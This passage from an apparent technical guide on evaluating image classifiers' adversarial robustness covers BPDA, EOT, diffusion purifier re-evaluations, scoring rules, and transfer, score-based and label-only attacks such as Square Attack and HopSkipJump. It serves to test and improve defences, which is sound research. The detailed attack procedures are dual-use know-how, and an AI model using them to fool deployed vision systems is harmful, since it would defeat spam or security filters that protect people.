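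Comparing attacks by iteration count can be misleading because some attacks do more work per iteration. Suppose attack A makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while attack B makes one backward pass and then four forward passes to choose the best of four step sizes. After 100 iterations, A has used 200 passes and B has used 500. If B breaks more images, the extra passes might be the only reason. A fair comparison would allow A 250 iterations, or several restarts that add up to 500 passes. It is also best to report forward and backward passes separately, since they may not take the same time.

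*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a public ranking of gradient-based attacks. The software counts forward and backward passes through each model and sets the same maximum total for every attack. Passes used for restarts and internal searches for good settings count towards that limit. The software also keeps the best altered image an attack finds at any point, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

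AttackBench scores attacks over a range of budgets, since one attack may be better at a small ε and another at a large one. For each model, it plots accuracy under each attack against ε. It then draws a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each ε. The closer an attack's curve is to the combined one, the higher its score, up to a maximum of 1. The attack's overall score, called its optimality, is the average of its scores across the models.

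This name is slightly too strong, because the combined curve is only the best result found so far. If every attack in the benchmark misses the same weakness, an attack can score 1 and still overestimate robustness. The overall score may also be a poor guide to the best attack for a particular ε or for an unusual defence.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results so far, which cover 102 attacks and nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It places Auto-PGD in a small group of consistently strong attacks, but only in some implementations. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's optimality was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the loss function. Evaluators should therefore name the library and version they used, and first run the attack on a public model for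 which they know what accuracy to expect.

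## Defences that randomise or clean the input

Most of the advice so far assumes that a defended model always gives the same output for the same image, and that an attacker can compute a useful gradient through the whole model. Some defences break one or both assumptions. They compress, blur, add noise to or redraw each image before classifying it, and many make new random choices each time. If g is the processing step, f the classifier and ω the random values, the system's output for an image x is f(g(x; ω)).

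An iteration count alone is a poor measure of attack strength when a defence randomises or cleans its input. If this preprocessing has no useful gradient, 1,000 iterations may achieve no more than ten. If it is random, each iteration follows the gradient for one set of random values, but the defence draws different values when it classifies the finished image. Accuracy can then level off because the updates partly cancel out, so doubling the iterations may make little difference even though the attack hasn't converged.

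### BPDA: a substitute for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 survey of broken defences, keeps the real g in the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute h in the backward pass:

∇ₓL ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

J_h(x) is the Jacobian of h, the matrix of how much each output value changes with each input value. The simplest substitute is the identity, h(x) = x. J_h(x) is then the identity matrix, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it unchanged to the original image.

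Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32, so that every value from 113 to 143 becomes 128. The slope within that range is zero, so ordinary PGD gets no useful gradient. Over longer distances the output rises about as fast as the input, so BPDA can approximate the rounding with the identity when it computes gradients. If a pixel starts at 140 and a higher value would increase the loss, BPDA keeps raising it, and at 145 the defence's output changes from 128 to 160.

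Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) computes gradients by replacing the defence's processing step with a differentiable substitute on the backward pass. It works if the substitute responds to changes in the image roughly as the real step does. The identity function meets this condition when processing leaves the image nearly unchanged, as many filters and compression methods do. A poor substitute can make the attack miss adversarial examples, but any it finds that fool the real defence are still valid.

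### Expectation over transformation: averaging over draws

Against a random defence, the attacker wants an altered image x′ that raises the loss for most of the random values the defence might draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the average loss, and estimates its gradient from K draws:

∇ E[L] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇L( f(g(x′; ωₖ)), y )

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, average the losses before taking the gradient, which gives the same result.

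EOT requires the attacker to draw ω the same way the defender does and to have a usable gradient for each draw. If g isn't differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw. The gradients must also agree to some extent across draws. If half of them point towards a brighter pixel and half towards a darker one, their average may be close to zero even though the attacker could break the defence on each draw separately.

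The error in an average of K draws shrinks with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose one entry of the gradient averages 1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 5. Assuming a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, an average of 20 draws 81%, and an average of 100 draws 98%. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so with one draw its steps are not much better than random guesses.

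### The cost, and how to divide it

An attack with 200 iterations and 20 draws per iteration takes 4,000 gradient computations per image per restart, compared with 200 for the same attack on a deterministic model.

An evaluator could divide 4,000 computations into 4,000 iterations with one draw each or 20 iterations with 200 draws each. Extra iterations average out some of the randomness because later steps can correct earlier ones, but only if the steps are small. Using more draws per iteration makes each step more reliable but can't make up for too few steps.

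The safest approach is to double the draws and the iterations separately, and stop when neither lowers accuracy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, did this for a defence called DiffPure:

| Iterations | Draws per iteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 45.83% |
| 200 | 40 | 45.64% |
| 400 | 20 | 46.16% |

The differences are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of more than one point.

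*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) recommends at least 64 draws when accuracy is critical and there is enough compute. The paper estimated the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each number of draws, and the estimates kept getting closer together up to about 64 draws. This is weaker evidence than an accuracy curve, because it comes from a single image and a steadier gradient may not make the attack succeed on more images. An evaluator could check whether it does for a particular defence by running the attack with 64 draws on a sample of the images that survive an attack with 20.

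Kassis and colleagues also reduced the time needed for large numbers of draws by processing them in parallel and stopping work on an image once the attack had succeeded. They could then use up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10, with a speed-up of as much as 41 times.

### Fixing the randomness first

Before using many random draws to estimate the gradient, an evaluator should try attacking the defence with the same fixed random values ω in both the attack and the final classification. This makes the system deterministic, so a single draw gives its exact gradient, provided that every step is differentiable.

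If PGD still fails at a perturbation budget so large that any classifier should make mistakes, the gradient is probably wrong or uninformative, and averaging more draws won't fix it. If PGD succeeds, the evaluator can let the random values vary again and measure how much accuracy rises.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use the same comparison to split a random defence's measured robustness into two parts:

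measured robustness = robustness with the random values fixed + a remainder due to randomness

The first part is useful for diagnosis, but it is not the accuracy a real attacker would face, because an attacker normally can't know values that the defender redraws for each input.

### How diffusion-based purification works

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie and colleagues (2022) used them in a defence called DiffPure, which adds a limited amount of noise to each image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural-looking image.

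The first stage can be written as one formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise (not the perturbation budget), and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t increases. DiffPure uses 100 of 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. With the usual schedule, this multiplies each pixel value by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale that usually runs from −1 to 1. An attack at 8/255 can change a value by only 0.06 on that scale. Too much noise would destroy the image's content as well as the attack.

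The second stage removes the noise in about 100 steps, each of which runs a large neural network and may add fresh noise of its own. Computing a gradient through all of them in the ordinary way takes too much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps on a GPU with 40 GB. Evaluators have used three ways round this:

- the adjoint method reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation numerically, and its accuracy depends on the solver;
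- a surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker computes the gradient through those;
- gradient checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which gives the full gradient but takes longer.

### DiffPure: from 71% to 46%, or 17%

Liu and Wei give DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%, and Li and colleagues give it as 71.29%. The two figures come from classifiers of different sizes. The table follows the larger one, WideResNet-70-16, through the main re-evaluations at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

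| Evaluation | Gradients | Iterations × draws | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | One pass | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | One pass | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Full | 200 × 20 | One pass | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | 100 × 10 | Majority of 10 passes | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, corrected | 100 × 10 | Every one of 10 passes correct | 17.19% |

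The second and third evaluations used PGD on 512 images. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack on 256, so their figures have standard errors of two to three percentage points.

Approximate gradients account for much of the gap. In Lee and Kim's tests on the smaller WideResNet-28-10, PGD with adjoint gradients left 74.38% accuracy, and PGD with surrogate gradients left 46.84%. (Their text attributes the second figure to direct gradients, but their table lists it under the surrogate process, which fits the memory limit.)

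They also found a case where the approximation reversed the conclusion. SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion, appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients. With full gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without the defence.

Measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With DiffPure and the smaller classifier, AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD, as does *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which notes that AutoAttack's version for random defences is sometimes less effective than its standard version. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. However, Kassis and colleagues got their low figures with AutoAttack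 after correcting the gradients and averaging them over parallel draws, so some of its earlier weakness may have come from how evaluators had connected it to the purifier.

Too few draws can also inflate accuracy. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure with the smaller classifier and 200 iterations of PGD but only five draws. They reported 54.10%, about seven points above Lee and Kim's result with 20 draws. The gradients may also have differed, so the number of draws may not explain the whole gap.

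A thorough test takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues computed 4,000 gradients per image, each through 100 denoising steps, so they had to run the denoising network 400,000 times per image, or about 205 million times for the 512 images. They repeated the test three times. When they used a faster sampling method to cut the purifier to five steps, the test took an amount of computation comparable to AutoAttack's, and the purifier was still nearly as robust.

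### Errors in "exact" gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found several mistakes in earlier code, including one caused by rounding. A widely used software library stores the time variable of the diffusion process in one number format, but the checkpointing code may use another, and the tiny differences add up over successive steps. In their test on one image, the error grew to about the size of the true gradient by DiffPure's standard 100 steps.

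Another mistake affects the evaluation of guided purifiers, which nudge the image back towards the input at each denoising step to preserve its content. The input affects the output through these nudges as well as through the noisy image, but standard code ignores the gradients through the nudges. In MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise, the input affects the output only through the nudges. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, but when Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients and used 128 draws, a majority vote over 128 passes was correct for only 25.78% of images.

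An evaluator can catch such errors with little compute by shortening the purifier to a few steps, computing its gradient the ordinary way, and comparing the result with the gradient from the memory-saving method under the same random values. The test also needs to cover longer runs, where small errors can build up.

### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

BPDA avoids the memory problem altogether, and for this reason many developers of purifiers treated it as the strongest available attack. Lee and Kim compared it with attacks that use gradients through the defence:

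| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, no guidance | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| GDMP, guided by pixel differences | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| GDMP, guided by structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA overestimated the robustness of every defence. The other column shows that guidance makes GDMP much easier to attack, whereas under BPDA guidance seems to make no difference.

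Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one, raising the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64, which helps explain the failure. Distance alone would not defeat BPDA, because a defence that only added noise could move an image just as far while keeping every change the attacker made.

The bigger problem is that the purifier shrinks some small changes to an image much more than others. With its random values fixed, it shrank a cloud of slightly different images from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. It mostly compressed changes that made the images look less natural, and largely preserved those that led to other natural-looking images. BPDA's backward pass replaces the purifier with the identity, which treats all these changes alike, so BPDA probably uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes. BPDA also can't exploit weaknesses in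 the denoising network, because its backward pass leaves the network out.

The problem isn't limited to diffusion models, since DISCO cleans images with a different kind of network. BPDA remains a sensible choice for rounding or JPEG compression, but for a learned purifier the backward pass needs a substitute that behaves like the purifier, such as a shorter diffusion process. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a purifier with a fast sampler, then tested the altered images on other filtering, compression and diffusion defences in front of the same classifier. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of only 4/255.

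### One pass, the worst pass or a majority vote

A random defence may classify the same altered image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a correct answer:

- **One pass:** the system classifies the final image once.
- **Worst of N:** the system classifies it N times, and a single mistake counts as a successful attack.
- **Majority vote:** the system classifies it N times and returns the most common label.

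These rules can give very different results for the same altered image. The table shows the chance that each rule counts an image as correctly classified, assuming that passes are independent, wrong answers agree with each other and the correct label wins a tie:

| Chance of a mistake on each pass | One pass | Worst of 10 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
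| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

The first row also shows why an evaluator should score unaltered images by the same rule as attacked ones. Worst-of-N scoring penalises occasional random mistakes unrelated to the attack. In the DiffPure test by Kassis and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images was 89.06% under worst-of-10 and 91.02% under majority voting.

Classifying each image once fairly estimates average accuracy over a large test set, but gives a noisy result for any one image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that it also understates the risk from attackers who resubmit an image. Their worst-of-N rule describes an attacker who can submit the same image several times, for example when logging in to an account. They typically set N = 10, assuming that the system will then block the attacker.

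Kassis and colleagues agree that one pass is inadequate, but they point out that some systems, such as spam filters, may never block anyone. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed against any random defence that has even a small chance of failing on the image. They therefore propose changing the defence to use majority voting, which raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45%.

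This comparison may overstate how much voting protects, because 17.19% is the accuracy against an attacker with ten attempts rather than the accuracy of a single pass. Lee and Kim found that combining several passes left robust accuracy about the same as with one pass, though it could raise accuracy on unaltered images by up to eight points. Voting mainly stops the attacker from succeeding by luck on a retry, and it multiplies the computation needed for every classification.

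(Kassis and colleagues also report an attack that left DiffPure with no more than 3.13% accuracy under majority voting. It limits a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the L∞ distance, so the result doesn't belong in the same comparison.)

The attack has to match the scoring rule. Under worst-of-N scoring, it can stop at the first wrong answer, but against a voting system it must continue until most passes are wrong. The evaluator can then publish the share of wrong passes for each image, so that readers can estimate accuracy for other numbers of attempts.

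### Does randomness count as robustness?

The groups also disagree about whether randomness is a real defence or only hinders the attacks researchers happen to use. Liu and Wei take the second view. They count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the random values are fixed, and classify the rest as gradient masking that EOT can't remove. They cite an earlier test in which controlling the randomness reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 16.8%.

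That figure is close to the 17.19% from worst-of-10 scoring, but it assumes an attacker who knows the random values in advance. Worst-of-10 scoring assumes one who gets ten attempts without knowing them, which is much more common in practice. Knowing the values in advance would matter if a defender used a predictable random number generator.

Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that EOT can mislead the attack by averaging gradients over all draws, and that the attack should concentrate on the draws where the image is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran this method with corrected gradients. Under majority voting, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, only three fewer correctly classified images out of 256 than with standard EOT. Against GDMP, it was weaker than standard EOT, leaving accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.8%. These results suggest that inaccurate gradients caused much of the problem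 that Wang, Fu and colleagues attributed to averaging, at least for these two defences.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added randomness in DiffAP, a purifier that draws entirely new noise at every step. They reported 91–93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with five draws. When the attacker computed gradients through a version with 100 noising steps instead of 1,000, accuracy fell to 82–84%. The attack improved with a less faithful copy of the defence, which suggests that the original gradients were poor. At 1,000 steps the noise also hides almost all of the input, so DiffAP relies on guidance much as MimicDiffusion does, and its evaluation needs the same check for missing gradients.

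Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, also use more noise, and report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. They say the defence doesn't rely on masked gradients, but conjecture that the extra noise helps against white-box attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. Liu and Wei would count that effect as masking. Attacking NADD with its random values fixed would show how much of the 44.23% depends on this effect. Repeated passes over the altered images would show how long the remaining accuracy lasts against an attacker who can try again.

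## Running black-box attacks

A black-box attack works without the model's weights or gradients. Evaluators run one either to measure how often an outsider could fool a system whose weights are private, or to check a white-box result. If a black-box attack fools the model on images where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was too weak.

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used an L2 budget of 2.0 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against L∞ attacks. PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8%. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, reduced it to 16.7% with at most 10,000 queries per image. Three other black-box attacks with the same query limit left accuracy between 80.1% and 95.9%, so an evaluator who ran only one of those would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

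An evaluator who wants to measure risk should give the attacker only what an outsider could obtain. If the black-box attack is instead meant to check a white-box result, it makes sense to give it every advantage, including a very similar substitute model and a generous query limit.

There are three main kinds of black-box attack:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Unit of effort | Typical budget |
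|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing from the target before the final attempt | Computation on substitute models | 10 iterations if untargeted, 40 to 300 if targeted |
| Score-based | The model's score for each class | Queries to the target | 10,000 per image |
| Label-only | The top label | Queries to the target | 1,000 to 10,000 per image, sometimes far more |

Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries than white-box attacks take iterations, and that it is not unusual for them to need over 100,000 queries. For query-based attacks, an iteration count is a poor substitute for a query count, because one iteration of Square Attack uses one query while one iteration of a label-only attack may use hundreds.

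### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and submits the resulting image to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes, even if their architectures and training data differ.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that the success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a model as close as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the original network is a natural choice. Because it is undefended, the evaluator can easily find images that it misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a strong adversarially trained model as a substitute.

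High confidence matters because the two models' decision boundaries differ slightly. An image that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. The attacker should therefore keep perturbing the image after the substitute first misclassifies it.

Suya and colleagues, in their survey of black-box attacks, measured this effect using four substitutes at once. The attacks fooled all the substitutes almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. For one fast targeted attack, the success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 iterations to nearly 80% in a longer run. Against one adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the loss on the substitutes was still increasing.

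An attacker who can't query the target has no reliable way to find the iteration count that works best against it. An evaluator who picks that count using the target's outputs gives the simulated attacker information that a real one would lack. Choosing the count on a separate model and then using it on the target would give a fairer estimate of risk.

Attacking several substitutes together usually helps too, because an image that fools them all is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The simplest version maximises their average loss:

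(1/K) Σₖ L(fₖ(x′), y)

Here f₁ to f_K are the substitutes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the attack success rate of a standard momentum attack with one substitute, and of a basic ensemble attack with four:

| Target | One substitute | Four substitutes |
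|---|---|---|
| ViT, undefended | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| Swin, undefended | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| HGD, a denoiser | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% |

The success rate in the last row counts every image the target misclassifies, including any it would have got wrong without an attack. Most of the attacks in the benchmark scored between 39% and 50% against this network, and even the single-step FGSM scored 40.0%. Much of the 40.6% is therefore probably error that would occur without an attack. A paper that defines success this way should also give the target's error rate on unaltered images.

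The choice of attack can matter even more than the number of substitutes. With a single ResNet-50 as the substitute, a basic iterative attack fooled HGD on 5.9% of images and a recent attack called OPS fooled it on 98.1%. OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image. A claim that a defence withstands transfer attacks therefore means little without the names of the attacks used.

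Wang and colleagues also recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them. Several studies instead submit unrounded pixel values, which an attacker could not do if they had to upload a file.

The benchmark's success rates may all be too high for attacks on a company's private model. The substitutes and targets were trained for the same ImageNet task, and Suya and colleagues point out that attacks can transfer much less successfully when the attacker's data has little in common with the target's. When they halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, success rates that had been close to 100% fell below 60%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) warns that a risk estimate based on a single budget is incomplete.

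### Five attackers and the all-or-nothing rule

Xie and colleagues tested their feature-denoising networks against the five best attackers from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network got all five altered versions right. This "all-or-nothing" rule, which the competition adopted in 2018, applies the per-image scoring described earlier to a group of attackers.

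The budget was 32 levels out of 256, twice the budget the networks had faced in training. These are the results on the ImageNet validation set:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 competition winner | 0.04% |
| 2017 winner, without the two attackers that hurt it most | 13.4% |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 43.1% |
| Same, with four extra blocks that do no denoising | 44.1% |
| Same, with four denoising blocks | 46.4% |
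| Same, with denoising blocks throughout | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner was HGD, a denoiser also included in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. An accuracy of 0.04% is about 20 images out of 50,000. Two attackers caused much of the drop in accuracy, but even without them HGD was almost 30 percentage points behind plain adversarial training.

Adversarial training accounts for most of the newer networks' accuracy. Four denoising blocks added 3.3 points, and about one of those points could have come from the extra layers alone.

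The 2018 competition was a harder test, with 48 attackers unknown to the defenders and a secret set of images. An entry by Xie and colleagues won with 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. All the other teams scored below 10%, many of them below 1%. The 50.6% and the 49.5% in the table are not directly comparable, because the networks, images and attackers were different.

The competition results are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who obtains the weights. The ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks kept 46.4% accuracy against the five black-box attackers, who had a perturbation budget of 32 levels. White-box PGD-2000 reduced its accuracy to 42.6% with half that budget, even though it was aiming for randomly chosen target classes.

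The five attackers also dated from the year before, so nobody had designed them for these networks.

### Score-based attacks

A score-based attacker can send images to the target and see its score for each class. One approach is to use the scores to estimate the gradient and then follow it as PGD would. For a single pixel value i, the estimate is:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ changes only that value. Each estimate takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. Later attacks save queries by changing all the values at once in n random directions u:

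∇L ≈ (1/n) Σ u · ( L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u) ) / 2h

With n = 50, each step takes 100 queries, whatever the size of the image, but the estimate is noisier.

Carlini and colleagues suggest three black-box attacks. ZOO is powerful but may fail when the loss surface is hard to optimise over. SPSA works better on such surfaces but has many settings that can be hard to tune. NES works with a limited number of queries but needs larger changes to the image.

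Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and change each colour channel in a stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong one, and otherwise undo it.
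4. Repeat until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The squares shrink as the attack continues. On an image 224 pixels wide, they go from 50 pixels across at the start of a 10,000-query run to 3 at the end.

Undefended models usually fail long before that. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks with an L∞ budget of 0.05, and successful attacks took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries. On the third network, the median was 1, so the stripes alone produced at least half of the successes.

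Attacks on defended models can require far more queries. One black-box attack on two adversarially trained MNIST networks used up to 20,000 queries in each of 50 restarts, or up to a million per image. It reduced accuracy to 88.25% on one network, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. On the other, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, slightly below the 93.33% left by the strongest previous attack. This close agreement supports the white-box figures.

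Square Attack also did well on the MNIST logit squeezing network. A single run of up to 20,000 queries reduced robust accuracy to 2.6%, while Mosbach and colleagues had needed 10,000 restarts of PGD to reduce it to 5.0%. On the CIFAR-10 version, Square Attack did worse, leaving 7.2%, compared with 1.7% for PGD with 100 restarts.

Score-based attacks also have weaknesses. If a defence rounds or thresholds its scores, small changes to the image may leave the output unchanged. Random defences can also mislead these attacks, because a score can improve by chance. Square Attack, for example, might keep a useless square after one lucky draw. Carlini and colleagues said in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

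### Label-only attacks

A label-only attacker sees only the model's predicted class. Most small changes to an image don't change the label, so the attacker has nothing to guide the search near the original. Label-only attacks, like the B&B attack, so start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack, from 2017, proposes random changes that would bring the image closer to the original. It keeps a change if the model still misclassifies the image. Otherwise it discards the change, wasting the query used to test it.

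Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the failures as well as the successes. Their untargeted attack has these steps, with the starting method as *Back in Black* (2021) describes it:

1. Add random noise to the original image until the model mislabels it.
2. Find the decision boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length.
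3. From the boundary point xₜ, query B points a short distance δ away in random directions u, and estimate which way leads further into the wrong class:

   g = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu) · u

Here φ is +1 if the model is wrong at that point and −1 if it is right.
4. Take a step in the direction of g, then search back towards the original image for a new boundary point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image is close enough or the queries run out.

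The estimate in step 3 is valid only near the boundary, which is why the attack keeps returning to it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one label-only attack in an evaluation. It is slower than a score-based attack, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident, because hiding or rounding the model's scores does not affect it.

However, attacks can be much less successful without the model's scores. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only targeted attack at 20% after 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks with every score succeeded almost every time. Many commercial systems return scores for only the top few classes. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, it did worse than a label-only attack over most of the range up to their limit of 100,000 queries. An evaluator testing a system that returns some scores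 should therefore run a label-only attack too.

### Plotting success against queries

Evaluators should report a query attack's success rate with its query limit, or preferably as a curve of success rate against number of queries. To draw the curve, the evaluator records the number of queries at which each image first fools the model, then plots the share of all attacked images that fool it within 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Images that never fool the model must still count in the total.

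Suppose an attack on five images succeeds after 1, 40, 300 and 6,000 queries, and fails on the fifth:

| Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

The average for the successful attacks is about 1,585 queries, which describes none of these images well.

Averaging queries over successes alone can also make a weak attack look efficient, because the average excludes the hard images it fails on. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this in their L2 tests on Inception-v3. An attack called SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that every attack in the comparison broke, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

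In a label-only attack, the working image fools the model from the start, so the evaluator should record a success only when that image comes within the perturbation budget. A second curve, plotting the median distance from the original image against the number of queries, shows whether the attack is still making progress.

As with Auto-PGD, the evaluator should run Square Attack separately for each query limit, because the attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the limit. A run planned for 10,000 queries is still using fairly large squares after 1,000, so its results at that point may understate what an attacker limited to 1,000 queries could do.

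When to stop the attack depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to check a white-box result, the attack should continue until the curve is flat. If it is meant to estimate risk, the limit should be the number of queries an attacker could make to the real system. Someone writing malware may be unable to query the victim's detector at all, while someone with an encrypted copy of a model on their own hardware can query it without limit.

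Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take under six minutes and 100,000 take just under an hour. A limit like this would barely delay an attack on one image, though it would hinder an attack on thousands. The price of the queries, or a monitor that detects many similar images, may be a bigger obstacle.

### What comparisons leave out

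Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that papers often compare attackers who have different information. For example, the paper that introduced ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four substitute models, compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues improved this baseline by using the same four models to run a transfer attack first, then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed.

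| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The combined attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. It is also a sensible default for measuring risk, since an outsider who can download a similar model would probably try it before making any queries.

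Their survey also shows that researchers have neglected some kinds of attackers. Only one of the attacks was designed for systems that return a few top scores. They found none for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. A published black-box result may therefore describe an attacker with either more or less information than a real one would have.

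Papers also often omit local computing time. Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for 30 minutes per batch instead of a fixed number of iterations, and this reversed the order of two of them because one ran nearly twice as fast as the other. Time also changed the ranking of label-only attacks. A method based on Bayesian optimisation, which models the results so far to choose each new query, broke more images than the simpler RayS attack at low query counts, but RayS broke more in the same running time.

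These transfer tests used only 100 images, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and small differences between attacks may be due to chance. Running time depends on the hardware, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, so an evaluator should report the number of forward and backward passes along with the time.

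## Perturbation budgets and checks that the attack works

A robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation budget, and the gap between two defences can change greatly at another. The two adversarially trained networks in Durgule's study were about two points apart at a budget of 0.1, but 60 points apart at 0.2. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy at several budgets and plot it against the budget, ε. The curve also helps find faults in the attack, because a working attack can't produce certain shapes.

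### Drawing accuracy against ε

For a defence that claims robustness at 8/255, an evaluator might proceed as follows:

1. Record accuracy at ε = 0, which is the accuracy on unaltered images.
2. Run the attack at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 levels out of 255.
3. Increase the step size in proportion to ε, so that the attack can still cross the permitted region.
4. Add larger budgets if accuracy has not yet reached zero.

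An altered image that fools the model at one budget is also allowed at every larger one, so the evaluator can count it as a success there and attack only the remaining images. But the resulting accuracy curve can never rise as ε grows, even if the attack gets worse. Running the attack separately at each budget on a small sample is a useful check for this.

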